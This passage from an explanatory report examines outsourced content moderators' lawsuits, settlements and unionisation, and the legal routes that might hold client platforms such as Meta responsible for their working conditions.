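American moderators got compensation sooner, through settlements. Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook in California through a staffing firm, sued the company in 2018 over psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the claims of about 11,250 moderators in four states, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Every moderator was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive more. YouTube agreed to pay $4.3 million in a similar case in 2022. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses. Facebook paid even though other firms employed the moderators, and the Kenyan claimants have sought the same result since 2022.

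### Who goes to court

The Kenyan claimants make up less than 0.2% of a worldwide workforce that probably exceeds 100,000. Moderators who sue are more likely than others to be ill, to have lost their jobs or to have found a lawyer. Journalists' interviews have a similar bias, because moderators who are content with their jobs have less reason to contact a reporter. TBIJ's team spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, and heard most often about mental health. Even among these interviewees, opinions differed about performance targets, and many thought they could meet them.

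Other pressures keep complaints about bad conditions out of court. Some moderators fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, and migrants who lose the job can also lose their right to stay in the country. Short contracts also discourage complaints. One of Tighanimine's co-authors said that workers who raise concerns could miss out on their next renewal. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how common these problems are, and could make them look more or less common than they are in any one country.

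Disputes can show how a client's decision affects workers. In Nairobi and Barcelona, Meta changed its orders and an outsourcer dismissed the staff. One well-documented case can establish this chain of events, but not how many outsourcers treat their staff the same way. Estimating that number would require contracts and dismissal records from a random sample of suppliers, including those that no one has sued.

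### What workers ask for and whom the law binds

In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content or labelled data for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in Nairobi. Moderators' unions have since created an international alliance. Working with UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, they ask for limits on exposure to disturbing material, achievable targets, secure jobs and counselling that continues after the job ends. TBIJ recommends similar changes, including access to a psychologist outside break time. TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey told its reporters that they had to use their wellness breaks to see a psychologist. Telus says its wellness breaks are unlimited.

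In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on African technology, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). The group argues that workers have to pursue a contractor because they cannot pursue the platform that benefits. More than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability that month (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*).

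These groups want to bind the client because it sets the budget. TBIJ gives Meta's yearly net profit as $62 billion and TP's as $589 million. Paying all 15,000 of Meta's reviewers $10,000 a year more would cost $150 million, which is about 0.2% of Meta's profit but about a quarter of TP's. An outsourcer that raised wages on its own could lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

Most employment law still applies to the company that signs the worker's contract. Some rules reach further:

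- **Employment and injury claims.** The precedent in the Kenyan case would make a client liable if it assigned and supervised the work. Scola's claim in California also targeted Facebook directly, but the settlement left the legal question open.
- **Disclosure.** The Digital Services Act's reporting duties cover outsourced moderators too, but the law does not set a minimum level of support.
- **Supply chains.** A French law of 2017 makes the largest companies based in France, such as TP, plan for and prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors. An EU directive will place similar duties on very large companies, including foreign ones with enough sales in the EU. Lawmakers have narrowed it and postponed compliance until 2029.
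- **Personal data.** A worker can use the GDPR against a client as well as an outsourcer, if the client holds data about that worker, such as accuracy scores from its review software.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, puts freedom of association, collective bargaining and social dialogue first among its measures of decent work in supply chains. The confidentiality agreements in the Kenyan documents make all three harder, because workers cannot safely compare their hours or targets. In June 2025 the ILO's member states agreed to draft a binding convention on work arranged through digital platforms. It is aimed at people who get their tasks through an app or website, so it would cover labellers on crowdsourcing sites more clearly than moderators employed by an outsourcer.
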